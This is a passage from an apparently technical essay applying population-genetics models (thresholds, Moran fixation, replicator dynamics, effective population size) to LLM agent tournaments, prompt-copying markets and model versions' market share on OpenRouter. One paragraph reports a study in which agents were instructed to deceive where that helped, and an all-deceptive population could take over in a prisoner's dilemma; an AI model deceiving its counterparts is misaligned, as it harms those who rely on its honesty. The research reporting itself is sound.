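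With ChatGPT-4o and the Default prompt, aggressive agents averaged 1.81 points a round against each other and 2.09 against cooperative ones. Cooperative agents averaged 1.55 against aggressive ones and 3.00 against each other. For an aggressive variant among cooperative parents, s_inv is 2.09 − 3.00 = −0.91 and η is 2.09 + 1.55 − 1.81 − 3.00 = −1.17. Both are negative, so the variant has a threshold share of the population, which is 0.91/1.17, or 78 percent. The variant loses ground below that share and gains ground above it.

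Willis and colleagues incidentally tested this threshold in their simulations, though they did not calculate it. They ran a Moran process with 12 agents, in which an agent's chance of being copied is proportional to its total payoff from playing all the others. A run stops when only one attitude is left.

Agents do not play themselves, which lowers the threshold a little in a population this small. Some runs started with eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral. According to the payoff table, all three types then earn almost exactly 21.4 points, so these runs began at the threshold. Aggression took over in 66 of 100 runs, about the two thirds expected by chance. When runs started with four agents of each type, well below the threshold, aggression took over in 14 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. An exact Moran calculation that treats cooperative and neutral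 agents as one type gives 61 and 21 percent, a reasonable match given that 100 runs leave a sampling error of 4 or 5 percentage points.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6), using 500 runs for each condition. From an even start, aggression took over in 2 to 27 percent of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 4 to 19 percent in the earlier study. Aggression did better when each player's move had a 10 percent chance of flipping by mistake, taking over in 14 to 40 percent of the new runs. This is probably because accidental defections are hard to tell from deliberate ones.

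The two studies report payoffs without these errors for 18 combinations of model and prompt. The table applies the mapping to six of these combinations, with a cooperative variant and an aggressive parent. Advantages are in points per round.

| Model and prompt | Advantage when rare | Advantage when the parent is almost gone | Outcome in a large population |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, Default | −0.26 | +0.91 | Spreads only above 22% |
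| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | −0.15 | +1.57 | Spreads only above 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prose | −0.31 | +0.78 | Spreads only above 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Default | +0.01 | +1.76 | Takes over |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Prose | +0.41 | +0.52 | Takes over |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Refine | +0.34 | +0.18 | Takes over |

None of the 18 combinations allows aggressive and cooperative agents to coexist. In five, the cooperative type does better only above a threshold share of the population, and in the other 13 it does better at every share. Its advantage grows as it spreads in every case except Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the Refine prompt. Most of the cooperative programs respond to cooperation by cooperating, so they earn the most when they meet each other.

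A trial at a low share can understate a variant's advantage, as it does for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the Default prompt. A single cooperative agent among aggressive ones earns only 0.6 percent more than they do, a difference most tests would miss. Once cooperative agents are common, they earn more than twice as much as the aggressive ones. In the support example, a trial at a low share would instead overstate the advantage of the look-up sentence.

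These tournaments could hardly have detected coexistence, even if the payoffs had allowed it, because every run continues until one type remains and the studies report only which type that was. Without the stopping rule, chance would still have removed one of the types fairly soon. Twelve agents in a Moran process have an effective population size of 6. For a pair that settles at 50 percent each, the exponent for the duration of coexistence is N_eff η/4, or 1.5η. Even if the variant's advantage fell by 100 percentage points as it spread, the exponent would be only 1.5.

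Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used a design that lets several types remain. Their populations of 24 agents mixed language models with classic hand-written strategies. In most tournaments, each of 12 types started with two copies. After each of five phases, they multiplied each type's number of copies by the square of its relative score, rounded the result, and adjusted the total back to 24. The language models nearly always survived.

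Five phases are too few to show that a mixture is stable, however, and the rounding hides small advantages. A type with two copies needs a score about 12 percent above average to reach 2.5 and be rounded up to three. A type with a 1 percent advantage would normally stay at two copies no matter how long the tournament ran.

### Imitation among 512 users

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* uses a much larger simulation, with 512 users, that does not stop when one type takes over. Users choose among three models and two attitudes, Collective and Selfish, which gives six types. In each of 2,000 generations, every user's agent plays four games in groups of 4 or 64. The user then compares results with another user chosen at random and switches to that user's type with a probability given by the Fermi rule with β = 1. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a type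 an advantage of about 5 percent per generation.

In groups of 64, Collective agents made up only 9 to 19 percent of the population across the three games, and total earnings were only 4 to 23 percent of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of 4, Collective agents made up 40 percent of the population in a public goods game and 56 percent in a game about sharing a resource that can run out. The researchers suggest that small groups sometimes consist entirely of Collective agents, which then do very well, and others copy them.

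These lasting mixtures look like coexistence, which the design allows, but random switching also soon brings back any type that dies out. In each generation, each of the 512 users has a 0.25 percent chance of switching to a random other model and the same chance of switching attitude, which adds up to two or three random switches per generation.

In the public-good game with groups of 64, Collective agents made up 11 percent of the population. If they had a constant disadvantage of 2 percent per generation, random switching alone would keep them at about that share, so they don't need an advantage when rare to persist.

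The 56 percent in the resource game is also compatible with no feedback. It is an average over 100 runs with a standard error of 2 points, so the standard deviation across runs was roughly 20 points. If each run had ended with almost all users on one attitude, the standard deviation would have been about 50 points, so most runs must have ended with a mixture. But if the two attitudes had earned the same, switching and drift would have produced an average of 50 percent and a standard deviation of about 17 points, which is close to what the simulation found. Turning off the random switches and starting runs from several different mixtures could distinguish this case from negative feedback.

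The third game, a collective-risk dilemma, resembles the example of the checking agents. Everyone gets 2 points if at least half the group contributes, and whoever doesn't contribute also keeps 1 point. In groups of two, agents that always contribute would coexist with agents that never do, at 50 percent each.

In groups of four, a contribution changes the result only if exactly one of the other three agents contributes. The chance of this is at most 4 in 9, so an agent that contributes gains at most 0.89 points on average, less than the 1 point it gives up. In groups of 64, it gains at most about 0.2 points. Larger groups therefore remove the coexistence that pairs would have. This is only a rough guide because the agents in the simulation can react to earlier rounds, but Collective agents did end at 18 percent in groups of four and 9 percent in groups of 64.

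### Calculations from payoff tables

Other researchers measure payoffs between agents and then calculate what selection would do, without copying them. They usually use the replicator equation, in which a type's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. For two types, this is the same as the earlier equation for selection without drift. Its solutions can settle on a mixture of types, so these studies can find coexistence if the payoffs support it.

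*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applied it to agents that submit programs and can read each other's code. All the agents used the model Kimi-K2. One type tried to maximise its payoff, another tried to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third had instructions to deceive where that helped. Each pairing played ten series of ten meetings, and the agents could rewrite their programs between meetings.

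The calculation found no stable mixture in either game. In the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid and can hurt an opponent by taking coins of the opponent's colour, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. The prisoner's dilemma had two stable states, one with all agents cooperative and one with all deceptive, and the starting mixture determined which was reached. The same kind of threshold appears in the tournaments.

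Small payoff errors could create or remove a mixture, especially when two types earn nearly the same. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) therefore resamples the payoff data 2,000 times to check how often the predicted direction of change stays the same. It also searches for balance points among every combination of its three personas and tests whether each point is stable, so it could have detected coexistence. When the agents could communicate, the population moved towards being entirely benevolent.

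The replicator equation ignores drift, so it says nothing about the chances of a single copy. For a finite population of N agents, one can calculate the probability of fixation exactly. Let T⁺(m) be the chance that the number of variant copies rises from m to m + 1 in one step, and T⁻(m) the chance that it falls to m − 1. The probability that a single copy takes over is then

p_fix = 1 / (1 + Σ_k Π_m T⁻(m)/T⁺(m))

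where k runs from 1 to N − 1 and m from 1 to k. This corresponds to Kimura's integral for an advantage that changes with the share. Under the Fermi rule, each ratio T⁻/T⁺ is exp(−β × gap), and the product plays the part of the function G.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, used this formula to calculate how often each of four textbook strategies would take over from another in a population of 100 playing a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. One strategy always cooperates and another always defects. Tit-for-Tat copies the opponent's last move, and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift changes its own move only after a bad result. They assumed that agents make the wrong move 5 percent of the time and set β to 0.1.

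With payoffs at a hundredth of their normal size, selection hardly matters and the population spends 27 percent of its time on always defecting, close to the 25 percent expected by chance. This share rises to 61 percent at normal size and 97 percent at ten times normal size. Changing the size of the payoffs leaves the incentives the same and changes only the strength of selection relative to drift.

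The team also had five language models play 10,000 games over the same range of payoffs. Larger payoffs reduced how often the models' play resembled always defecting, from an average of 44 percent at the smallest scale to 28 percent at the largest. This does not contradict the calculation, since nobody selected or copied the models. But it means that the published fixation probabilities apply to the textbook strategies and cannot be read as predictions for language-model agents.

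This calculation also rules out coexistence by assuming that new strategies are so rare that each one takes over or dies out before the next arrives. The population then jumps between states in which all members use the same strategy, and the calculation gives how long it spends in each. If two strategies did coexist, they might do so for a time that grows exponentially with population size, and new strategies would have to be even rarer for the assumption to hold.

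*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) makes the same assumption for part of its analysis, but uses payoffs from five real language models playing a collective-risk dilemma in groups of six. From these payoffs, the study calculates how often one model would take over from another and, from that, how much time a population would spend on each.

The study also calculates the expected change in a model's share at every possible mixture of two models. If that change is positive below some share and negative above it, the two models can coexist. This calculation could therefore reveal a mixture that the takeover probabilities cannot. The payoffs come from tables with different numbers of each model, so the study measures advantages at several shares, in steps of a sixth. However, its types are entire models, which differ in far more than one sentence of a prompt.

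### Prompts that copy themselves through a market

Pilgrim and colleagues simulated markets in which agents do arithmetic and never play against each other. After 25 rounds, an average of only 1.3 of the 20 founding agents still had descendants in the market that charged for tokens, compared with 6.7 in the runs without selection. In another market, which paid agents for every answer and fined them for wrong ones, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent, and an average of 5.1 founding agents still had descendants.

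The low turnover of agents in the market that rewarded accuracy suggests that the five surviving lines are not a sign of several kinds of accurate prompt coexisting. In that market, 0.74 agents went bankrupt and were replaced per round, compared with about 2.0 in the market that charged for tokens. The researchers fixed the number at 2 in the runs without selection. A whole accuracy run therefore had about 18 replacements, fewer than the number of agents, while runs in the other two conditions had about 50.

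By chance alone, it would take about 360 replacements on average for all 20 agents to descend from one founder. That is 180 rounds at the higher turnover and nearly 490 at the lower one. Several lines should therefore still be present after 25 rounds, even if nothing protects the rarer ones.

Selection in the accuracy market was also stronger than the difference between 5.1 and 6.7 surviving lines suggests. A calculation that assumes no selection gives about 6 surviving lines after 50 replacements, close to the actual figure for the runs without selection. After 18 replacements it gives about 10, twice as many as survived in the accuracy market. On average, the largest line made up 47 percent of the final population in the accuracy market, 32 percent without selection, and 93 percent when tokens cost money.

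The rules of the accuracy market may also explain its low turnover. An agent earned 100 units for a correct answer and lost 400 for a wrong one, so it could avoid bankruptcy if it was right more than 80 percent of the time. As better prompts spread, most agents passed that level and few went bankrupt. Copying happened only after a bankruptcy, so it largely stopped, and the remaining lines might have persisted indefinitely.

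The design also included little that could have produced negative feedback. An agent's answers and costs did not depend on what the other agents did, and being rare gave a prompt no advantage.

The results also don't test the formulas for slightly better variants, because the advantages were large. At the start, a typical agent in the token market used about 310 tokens per question, at one unit each, and earned 100 units, so it lost about 210 units per round. It began with 1,000 units and went bankrupt in the fifth round. An agent that used fewer than 100 tokens per question could stay for the entire run.

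Small differences in profit could have large effects because each newcomer's prompt came from one of the five most profitable agents, chosen at random. Each of the five supplied the prompts for a fifth of the newcomers on average, four times its share of the population, whether it had beaten the sixth-best agent by one token or a hundred.

Finally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reworded every prompt it passed on and was allowed to add or remove instructions, so only family lines could spread. The 30 runs produced 1,751 reworded prompts. The rewording itself may have favoured longer answers. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent in the ten runs without selection, but with so few runs this could be chance.

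### Measuring a small advantage at several shares

No one seems to have published an experiment that started two slightly different versions of an agent at several population shares and measured how one version's advantage changed with its share, as Ascensao and colleagues did with bacteria. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* comes closest. The tournaments and payoff tables mostly compare agents with opposite instructions, whose payoffs can differ by tens of percent. They show that feedback between language-model agents can be strong and often favours the more common type, but they do not measure how strong it is between a parent and a lightly edited copy.

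An operator could measure how the variant's share affects both versions' performance, without letting the variant spread, by holding that share at, say, 1, 20, 80 and 99 percent for a while. Both versions would need to use the same database, customers or other resources as they would in normal operation, because testing each agent alone would miss any feedback through those resources.

The main difficulty is the amount of data required. Suppose that the parent completes 80 percent of its tasks and the variant 82 percent, as in the support example. The operator needs about 6,000 tasks from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Showing that the variant has this advantage when its share is 20 percent but not when its share is 80 percent takes about 12,000 tasks from each version at each share, or nearly 50,000 in total.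 These figures assume that tasks are independent, so the operator would need more tasks if customers asked similar questions during the same week.

Comparing the variant with its parent takes even more traffic when the variant's share is low, because it handles so few of the tasks. At a 1 percent share, about 2,900 tasks from the variant are enough, since the parent's success rate is known almost exactly, but the fleet has to complete 290,000 tasks for the variant to handle that many. For the hypothetical company with 5,000 agents, that is 58 tasks per agent. A population of 12 or 20 agents would need far longer, and in most of the published experiments selection would have changed the population well before then.

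## How deployed model versions gain and lose users

Companies that buy access to language models often switch between them, and their purchase records show models gaining and losing share on a far larger scale than a tournament of 12 or 20 agents. The records cover whole models, so they cannot give a value of s or η for an agent with one changed sentence. They do show how long a version stays in use and whether customers' choices follow the growth law that the fixation formulas assume.

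### Two laws for a small advantage

Under constant selection, the log odds of a variant's share rise by s every generation, so any lasting advantage eventually brings the share close to 100 percent.

Economists usually model customers differently. In the *logit choice* model, each customer compares the products on offer and picks the one they value most. That value is the product's general quality plus a personal element that varies between customers. If the personal elements follow a certain bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution) and the variant's quality exceeds the parent's by δ, the variant's share of customers is

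f = e^δ / (1 + e^δ)

Here the log odds equal δ instead of rising by a fixed amount each generation. With δ = 0.1, about 52.5 percent of customers choose the variant, and that share stays constant if nothing else changes. The share is 73 percent with δ = 1 and 95 percent with δ = 3. Because δ is measured relative to the spread of customers' tastes, a better product comes close to a monopoly only if its lead is large compared with that spread.

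In a copying process, a type's chances to multiply depend on how many copies it already has, but a customer choosing from a menu of models can ignore what everyone else uses. A variant with no users can therefore win half the market soon after its release. Bad luck cannot eliminate it for good, because the next customer can still pick it, so there is no fixation probability to calculate. Parent and variant coexist even though being rare does not make the variant better for any customer.

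### Sales on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models through one interface and can switch models by editing a line of code. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reconstructs its weekly sales from archived web pages and the company's public data service. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 model developers between February 2024 and October 2026. Each version is a fixed set of weights, so its answers do not get worse with age. Because weekly volume grew from 12 billion tokens to 164 trillion, the paper mainly tracks each version's share of revenue.

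The researchers classed 62 versions as frontier versions, meaning that each ranked in the top tenth by capability among the versions available at its launch. Customers take a few weeks to adopt a new version, so the researchers measured its decline from the fourth week. The median frontier version then lost half its revenue share in twelve weeks and three quarters in twenty weeks. After a year it kept about 4 percent of that share.

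A version can lose market share without losing copies, unlike in the Moran process, where the population is fixed. Among frontier versions still on sale a year later, the median version's revenue on the platform was only 8 percent lower than at the start, because the market had grown about twelvefold. Developers withdrew versions after a median of 16 months, by which time most of the demand had moved elsewhere and the typical version had about 1 percent of its peak share.

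OpenRouter's customers are not typical AI users. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, estimate that the platform handles about 2 percent of the world's tokens and think it over-represents developers and other sophisticated users. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, notes that the paper's data leave out consumer apps such as ChatGPT and some popular coding tools. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies with negotiated contracts to change versions more slowly than OpenRouter's customers. They expect old versions to lose traffic in consumer apps at least as fast as on OpenRouter, because the provider usually changes everyone's default model at once.

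The data also measure tokens and dollars, not agents. One busy coding agent can outweigh thousands of short conversations, and an edit to a customer's prompt does not show up.

### Why versions lose share

Zhang and colleagues explain the decline with a logit choice model. In simplified form, it is

ln(q_i / q_0) = θk_i − λ ln(p_i) + other terms

Here q_i is version i's share of the platform's tokens, and q_0 is the combined share of free models and small models outside the data set. The capability k_i comes from benchmark scores and is measured in standard deviations, and p_i is the price. The other terms include speed, the developer and the week. The researchers estimate θ at 2.74, so, other things being equal, a version one standard deviation more capable than another has about 15 times its share. An advantage of δ = 0.1 corresponds to a capability lead of less than 0.04 standard deviations.

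The frontier advances by about one standard deviation a year. This lowers the log odds of an unchanged version by roughly 0.05 per week, so rivals erase an advantage of 0.1 in about two weeks. A constant selective disadvantage would produce the same steady fall in log odds, so the decline alone cannot show whether customers choose from a menu or copy one another.

In applications that use OpenRouter, a new frontier version typically joins the ten most-used models about a week after it reaches the platform, and its share peaks after about four weeks. To grow from 0.1 to 10 percent in four weeks by copying alone, a version would need a selection coefficient of about 1.2 per week. Such fast growth more plausibly comes from users choosing the new version from a menu of models.

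The researchers traced where a version's lost share goes by assuming that versions at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices stay equally appealing. If these versions lose share as a group, their alternatives must have improved, and the sales data show which ones grew. By this method, newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of the share a frontier version lost in its first year.

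That estimate is based on only 28 versions. It falls to 68 percent with another definition of the frontier, and to 53 percent if the comparison group consists of versions at least a year old. The share taken by the same developer's newer versions is also uncertain, at 10 to 14 percent in the basic model but about a third if customers see one developer's versions as closer substitutes for one another.

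A successor can matter much more in individual cases than these averages suggest. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had over 80 percent of paid revenue on the platform in early 2025, and lost three quarters of that within four weeks of the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fradkin saw no obvious change in the use of other developers' models after the same release, and no clear drop in the use of any competing model after the releases of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These findings are compatible with rivals taking most of the lost *share*, since a model whose usage stays level in a growing market still loses share.

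### Are the slower markets niches?

How quickly a model version loses share depends strongly on what customers use it for. In programming, a frontier version's share of tokens falls by 0.081 log points (about 8 percent) per week and halves in about nine weeks. In role-play, it falls by 0.024 log points per week and halves in about seven months. Zhang and colleagues measured no decline in translation.

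Older versions may decline slowly in role-play and translation because users there are less sensitive to capability, not necessarily because these versions have found niches where newcomers cannot easily displace them. The researchers estimate this sensitivity, θ, at 3.0 in programming and 0.5 in trivia. They predicted how quickly a version should lose share by multiplying each use's θ by the rate at which the models serving that use improved, with a small correction for the version's own share.

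Across twelve uses, the measured rates averaged about 0.96 times the predicted ones, though programming was 38 percent faster than predicted and role-play 38 percent slower. A version in a market with a low θ still falls to a negligible share, but takes longer to do so.

Translation fits the predicted decline of 0.032 per week poorly, partly because translation customers keep adopting a version for most of its first year, so the average combines a long rise with the later fall. A frontier version's mean share of translation tokens grew from 1.6 percent in its second month to 3 percent towards the end of its first year, while its mean share of programming tokens fell from 4.3 to 0.5 percent. Measured from each version's peak, the share in translation declines at about a third of the predicted rate.

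A version with a true niche would regain share after losing some. Suppose that 60 percent of traffic is programming, where every customer prefers model A, and the rest is translation, where they all prefer model B. If A falls to 50 percent, some programmers are using the model they like less, and they will switch back. A cannot grow past 60 percent, because the remaining customers prefer B. The two groups of customers are like the two foods that let bacterial strains coexist.

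Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that no single model led in every use. In late 2025, translation customers used much less capable models than programmers did and paid an average of $0.17 per million prompt tokens, so a cheap model could do well in translation while a more capable one dominated programming.

But this niche is filled by a kind of model rather than a single version, so a new cheap version can take it over from an old one. In Avida, too, the roles lasted while the species filling them changed. Translation also had the most concentrated usage of any category. Demirer and colleagues' concentration index implies that the leading model typically held 80 to 90 percent of that usage. Models used for translation were replaced slowly, but there was little coexistence among them.

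### Customers who stay and customers who use several models

Some users stay with a model for a long time. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) grouped OpenRouter users by the month in which they first used a model. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40 percent of those who began with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still using it five months later. The researchers suggest that the first model to solve a customer's problem becomes hard to replace. Some users of DeepSeek models also left and came back, perhaps after trying alternatives.

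These figures count anyone still active as a retained user, even someone who has moved 90 percent of their work elsewhere. The two groups also stand out partly because the researchers looked at many groups and picked the most loyal.

Zhang and colleagues studied 277 applications and found that a frontier version's share of an application's tokens fell by 5.6 percent per week. This shift within applications accounted for the whole platform-wide decline in the first half-year. Applications that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest. Many customers can therefore keep using a model while moving most of their work to others.

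Many customers also use more than one model. In Borri and colleagues' data, the average account uses more than five models, and 70 percent of accounts use at least two providers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of chat assistants, mostly through technology forums. Of the 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82 percent had used two or more assistants in the previous six months. Figures like these include people who try a new model once and people who replace an old model with a new one.

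By contrast, using records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, Demirer and colleagues found that just over half of firms used only one model in a given month. Most of the others gave more than 90 percent of their usage to one model, and the researchers interpret the small remainder as experimentation. A substantial minority used a second model for at least 15 percent of their work, which looks more like a lasting division of tasks.

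Payment data do not yet show whether firms will keep paying several developers. According to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, which uses payments Ramp processes for US businesses, 79 percent of Anthropic's customers in January 2026 also paid OpenAI. Of all businesses, 16 percent paid both, twice as many as a year earlier. Ramp considered two explanations. Firms may want different tools for different teams, or they may be testing a second supplier before choosing one.

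Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that by April, 52 percent of the businesses that used either Anthropic or OpenAI used both. Combined with the report's adoption rates, this implies that about 23 percent of all businesses now paid both. Use of both was still spreading, but more firms were also using Anthropic without OpenAI, so the fraction of Anthropic's customers who also paid OpenAI had fallen to about two thirds.

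### What favours the common version

Customers' choices usually depend on what others use, contrary to the simple choice model's assumption. Developers write integrations for popular models first, colleagues recommend what they know, and software comes with a default model. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* gives the example of Gemini, which comes bundled with Google's office software.

A single formula can cover both choice from a menu and copying. Suppose that a customer who is choosing now picks the variant with odds of

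e^δ × (f / (1 − f))^a

The exponent a measures how much the current share influences the customer's choice. If a = 0, the customer ignores the current share, which gives logit choice. If a = 1, choices follow the current shares with a slight tilt towards the better version, as in a copying process. If a is below 1, the log odds settle at δ/(1 − a). The table shows the result for δ = 0.1.

| Influence of current share, a | Long-run outcome for the variant |
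|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 73% |
| 1 | Approaches 100% |
| 1.1 | Spreads only from above 27% |

A small advantage leads to dominance only if imitation is nearly as strong as in pure copying. If imitation is even stronger, the better version can fail because it started out rare, just as the new message format can fail if it starts below its threshold.

This effect is different from switching costs. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists several of these, including reconnecting tools and credentials and redoing prompts and in-house tests tuned to the old model's behaviour. Switching costs make customers more likely to keep the model they already use, whether it is common or rare, so they mainly slow movement in both directions. Being common is an advantage only when something makes new customers more likely to pick the popular version,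 such as a default or a large public library of prompts.

The same paper cites closed models' share of OpenRouter usage as evidence that switching costs matter. Closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2025, though they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models with about 90 percent of their performance. But OpenRouter is where switching is easiest, and customers may care a great deal about the remaining 10 percent of performance. With a θ of 2.74, a capability lead of just half a standard deviation multiplies a version's share by about four.

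Awan and colleagues found that people whose first AI assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had switched to it from a competitor. Habit may explain the difference, but people who had already left one assistant may also be harder to please.

### New versions arrive before the long run

The table compares the two laws for a variant that starts with 5 percent of the combined users of parent and variant. Under constant selection, the variant grows 1 percent faster than its parent per week. Under logit choice, it has δ = 0.1, and its log odds close 12 percent of the remaining gap to their final value each week, the rate Zhang and colleagues estimate for OpenRouter.

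| Time since start | Share under constant selection | Share under logit choice |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 5.6% | 36% |
| 26 weeks | 6.4% | 50% |
| 52 weeks | 8.1% | 52.4% |
| 16 months | 9.6% | 52.5% |

Developers withdraw a typical version after sixteen months. By then, the variant with a constant advantage of 1 percent per week has grown from 5 percent to only about 10 percent. It would need more than five years to reach half. To reach 95 percent within sixteen months, it would need an advantage of about 8.5 percent per week.

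When users choose between models by a logit rule, the models' shares of users come close to equilibrium in half a year, but only if the set of available models stays the same. Zhang and colleagues followed four leading versions and found that competitors released more than one comparable or better model every two weeks. Each version's own developer also released between 7 and 19 successors during its life. Demirer and colleagues found that none of the ten models that led OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed in February.

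A coexistence time of a million weeks or a fixation probability after several hundred weeks therefore has little practical meaning for these products. The early stage matters more. Predicting whether a variant will be common next quarter requires its current share, its growth rate and the date of the next release.

Selection would have more time to act if an operator kept the same model for years and changed only small parts of an agent. OpenRouter's figures are a poor guide to how often this happens, because such operators are the least likely to use OpenRouter.

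### Estimating s_inv and η in deployment

With weekly shares of a parent and its variant, one can in principle estimate both numbers from

change in log odds = s_inv − ηf + noise

Fitness here is the weekly change in the log odds of a variant's share, the same logit measure used in the experiments with bacteria. A straight line is fitted to each week's change plotted against the variant's share at the start of that week. The line's value at a share of zero is s_inv, and its downward slope is η.

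*Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (2021) uses maximum likelihood to estimate a separate selection coefficient for each range of shares. This method is more flexible because the relationship between share and selection doesn't have to be a straight line. But it assumes that all the traits in the data follow the same relationship, so an operator who pooled many pairs of agents would learn about the typical pair and could be wrong about any one of them.

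One customer may run thousands of copies and switch them all to another version on the same day. Simple sampling formulas treat every copy as an independent choice, so they would make the estimates look far too precise. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* fits players' choices of moves with the Dirichlet-multinomial distribution, which allows more variation than independent choices would produce. The same distribution would suit customers of different sizes.

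The main obstacle is that a variant's share seldom changes enough in the time available. With s_inv = 0.01 and η = 0.04 per week, a variant that starts at 5 percent reaches about 8 percent after sixteen months, while its weekly advantage falls from 0.80 to 0.67 percent. One large customer switching variants could hide a difference that small.

A staged roll-out can cover a wider range of shares. As in the test that counts completed tasks, the operator could hold the variant at several shares, but this time assign the shares to different regions at random and record how many customers keep each version. If the feedback comes from a shared resource such as a database, each region needs its own, or the regions will influence one another. Running all the shares at the same time also prevents a seasonal drop in use from being mistaken for an effect of the variant's spread.

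Such a test needs many customers. In Ramp's data, about 4 percent of businesses cancel each month. A variant that lowered this to 3.6 percent would gain an advantage of only 0.4 percent per month through retention. At the statistical standard used for the support agents' tasks, detecting that advantage would take about 36,000 customers on each version. Showing that it changes with the variant's share would take even more.

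**Price changes can look like feedback.** Zhang and colleagues note that the developers of two heavily used versions, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, raised their low introductory prices after customers had adopted the versions. A variant with such a discount grows quickly while it is rare and more slowly once it is common, even if its share has no effect on its quality. The price of Gemini 2.5 Flash roughly tripled. At the researchers' lowest estimate of price sensitivity, that increase would eventually cut the odds of choosing it by more than half.

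Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price its customers paid per million tokens fell by 41 percent from its peak in March 2026. A market-wide fall like this does not matter if it affects the parent and variant equally, but it could favour whichever version uses more tokens.

**Novelty fades with time, whatever the variant's share.** Customers may try a new version out of curiosity and then go back. The operator can tell this novelty effect apart from feedback by raising the variant's share and later lowering it. If the lost advantage returns when the share falls, the share was the cause; otherwise, novelty is the more likely explanation.

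**New rivals arrive too often for simple before-and-after comparisons.** In Zhang and colleagues' data, an established version's log revenue share fell by 0.26 on average in the four weeks after a comparable rival's release. It fell by 0.24 in the few four-week periods with no such release nearby. Releases may well have caused both declines, since customers take weeks to move, but we cannot tell from this comparison.

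Fradkin adds that a new model may bring new customers to the platform, which changes every model's share even if no one switches models. Comparing the parent and variant only with each other removes much of this problem, because a rival that takes the same fraction of users from each leaves the ratio of their users unchanged. A rival that closely resembles the variant would still take a larger fraction of the variant's users than of the parent's.

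Even when prices and rivals stay the same, slow adjustment by customers can look like an advantage for the rarer version. Under logit choice, again with δ = 0.1, the variant's quality is the same at every share, and customers move gradually towards a split of 52.5 to 47.5, closing 12 percent of the gap each week. The variant's log odds rise by 0.18 per week at a share of 20 percent and fall by 0.15 per week at 80 percent. A straight line through these two points gives s_inv = 0.29 and η = 0.55, which wrongly suggests a large advantage for the rarer version.

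An operator could tell these cases apart by watching which version first-time customers choose when the two are listed in random order and neither is the default. If customers choose on quality and taste alone, about 52.5 percent will pick the variant whether its current share is 5 or 95 percent. If they imitate existing users, that percentage will rise with the variant's share. If the variant works better when few others use it, as with the overloaded order database, a smaller percentage of the new customers who try both versions will pick it as its share grows.

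## How bulk copying, saved weights and retraining change the predictions

The fixation formulas assume that copies multiply through many small, independent events, that a type with no copies left cannot return, and that new copies have the same inherited traits as the ones they came from. In software, bulk copying breaks the first assumption, saved weights break the second, and retraining breaks the third. Each break changes a different part of the model.

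### When a whole fleet switches at once

When a company moves 5,000 agents to a new version in one afternoon, it makes one decision, so the randomness in a variant's spread comes almost entirely from decisions about whole fleets, not from single agents. Suppose every operator runs one version on its entire fleet, and fleet i holds a share w_i of all instances. Once per generation, each operator independently picks a version. The probability of picking the variant equals f, its current share of all instances, apart from a small effect of selection.

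The variant's new share is the sum of w_i over the fleets that picked it. Each fleet adds w_i² f(1 − f) to the variance of that sum, so the total variance is f(1 − f) Σw_i². In the diffusion, drift has a variance of f(1 − f)/N_eff. The two expressions agree if

N_eff = 1 / Σw_i²

Bulk copying therefore increases the drift term, V(f), without changing the selection term, M(f). A million agents in 200 equal fleets have an effective population size of 200, or about 100 if the fleets switch one at a time, as copies do in the Moran process.

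Fleets of unequal size lower N_eff further. If one operator runs 30 percent of the million agents and 199 others share the rest equally, N_eff is only about 11. Adding more small operators cannot raise N_eff above 1/0.3², also about 11, as long as the largest operator keeps its 30 percent share.

For a variant with s_inv = 0.01 and η = 0.04, the exponent that governs the duration of coexistence is N_eff s_inv²/η. This exponent would be 2,500 with a million independent agents, and chance would practically never end the coexistence, but it is 0.5 with 200 equal fleets. In that case, a variant that starts at its balance share of 25 percent coexists with its parent for about 290 generations on average, compared with 225 without selection.

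Bulk copying also makes it harder to predict whether a variant with a constant advantage will take over. Among a million independent agents, a variant with a 1 percent advantage and a 5 percent share is practically certain to take over. If the agents are grouped into 200 equal fleets, the probability that it takes over is 18 percent.

### When the diffusion itself fails

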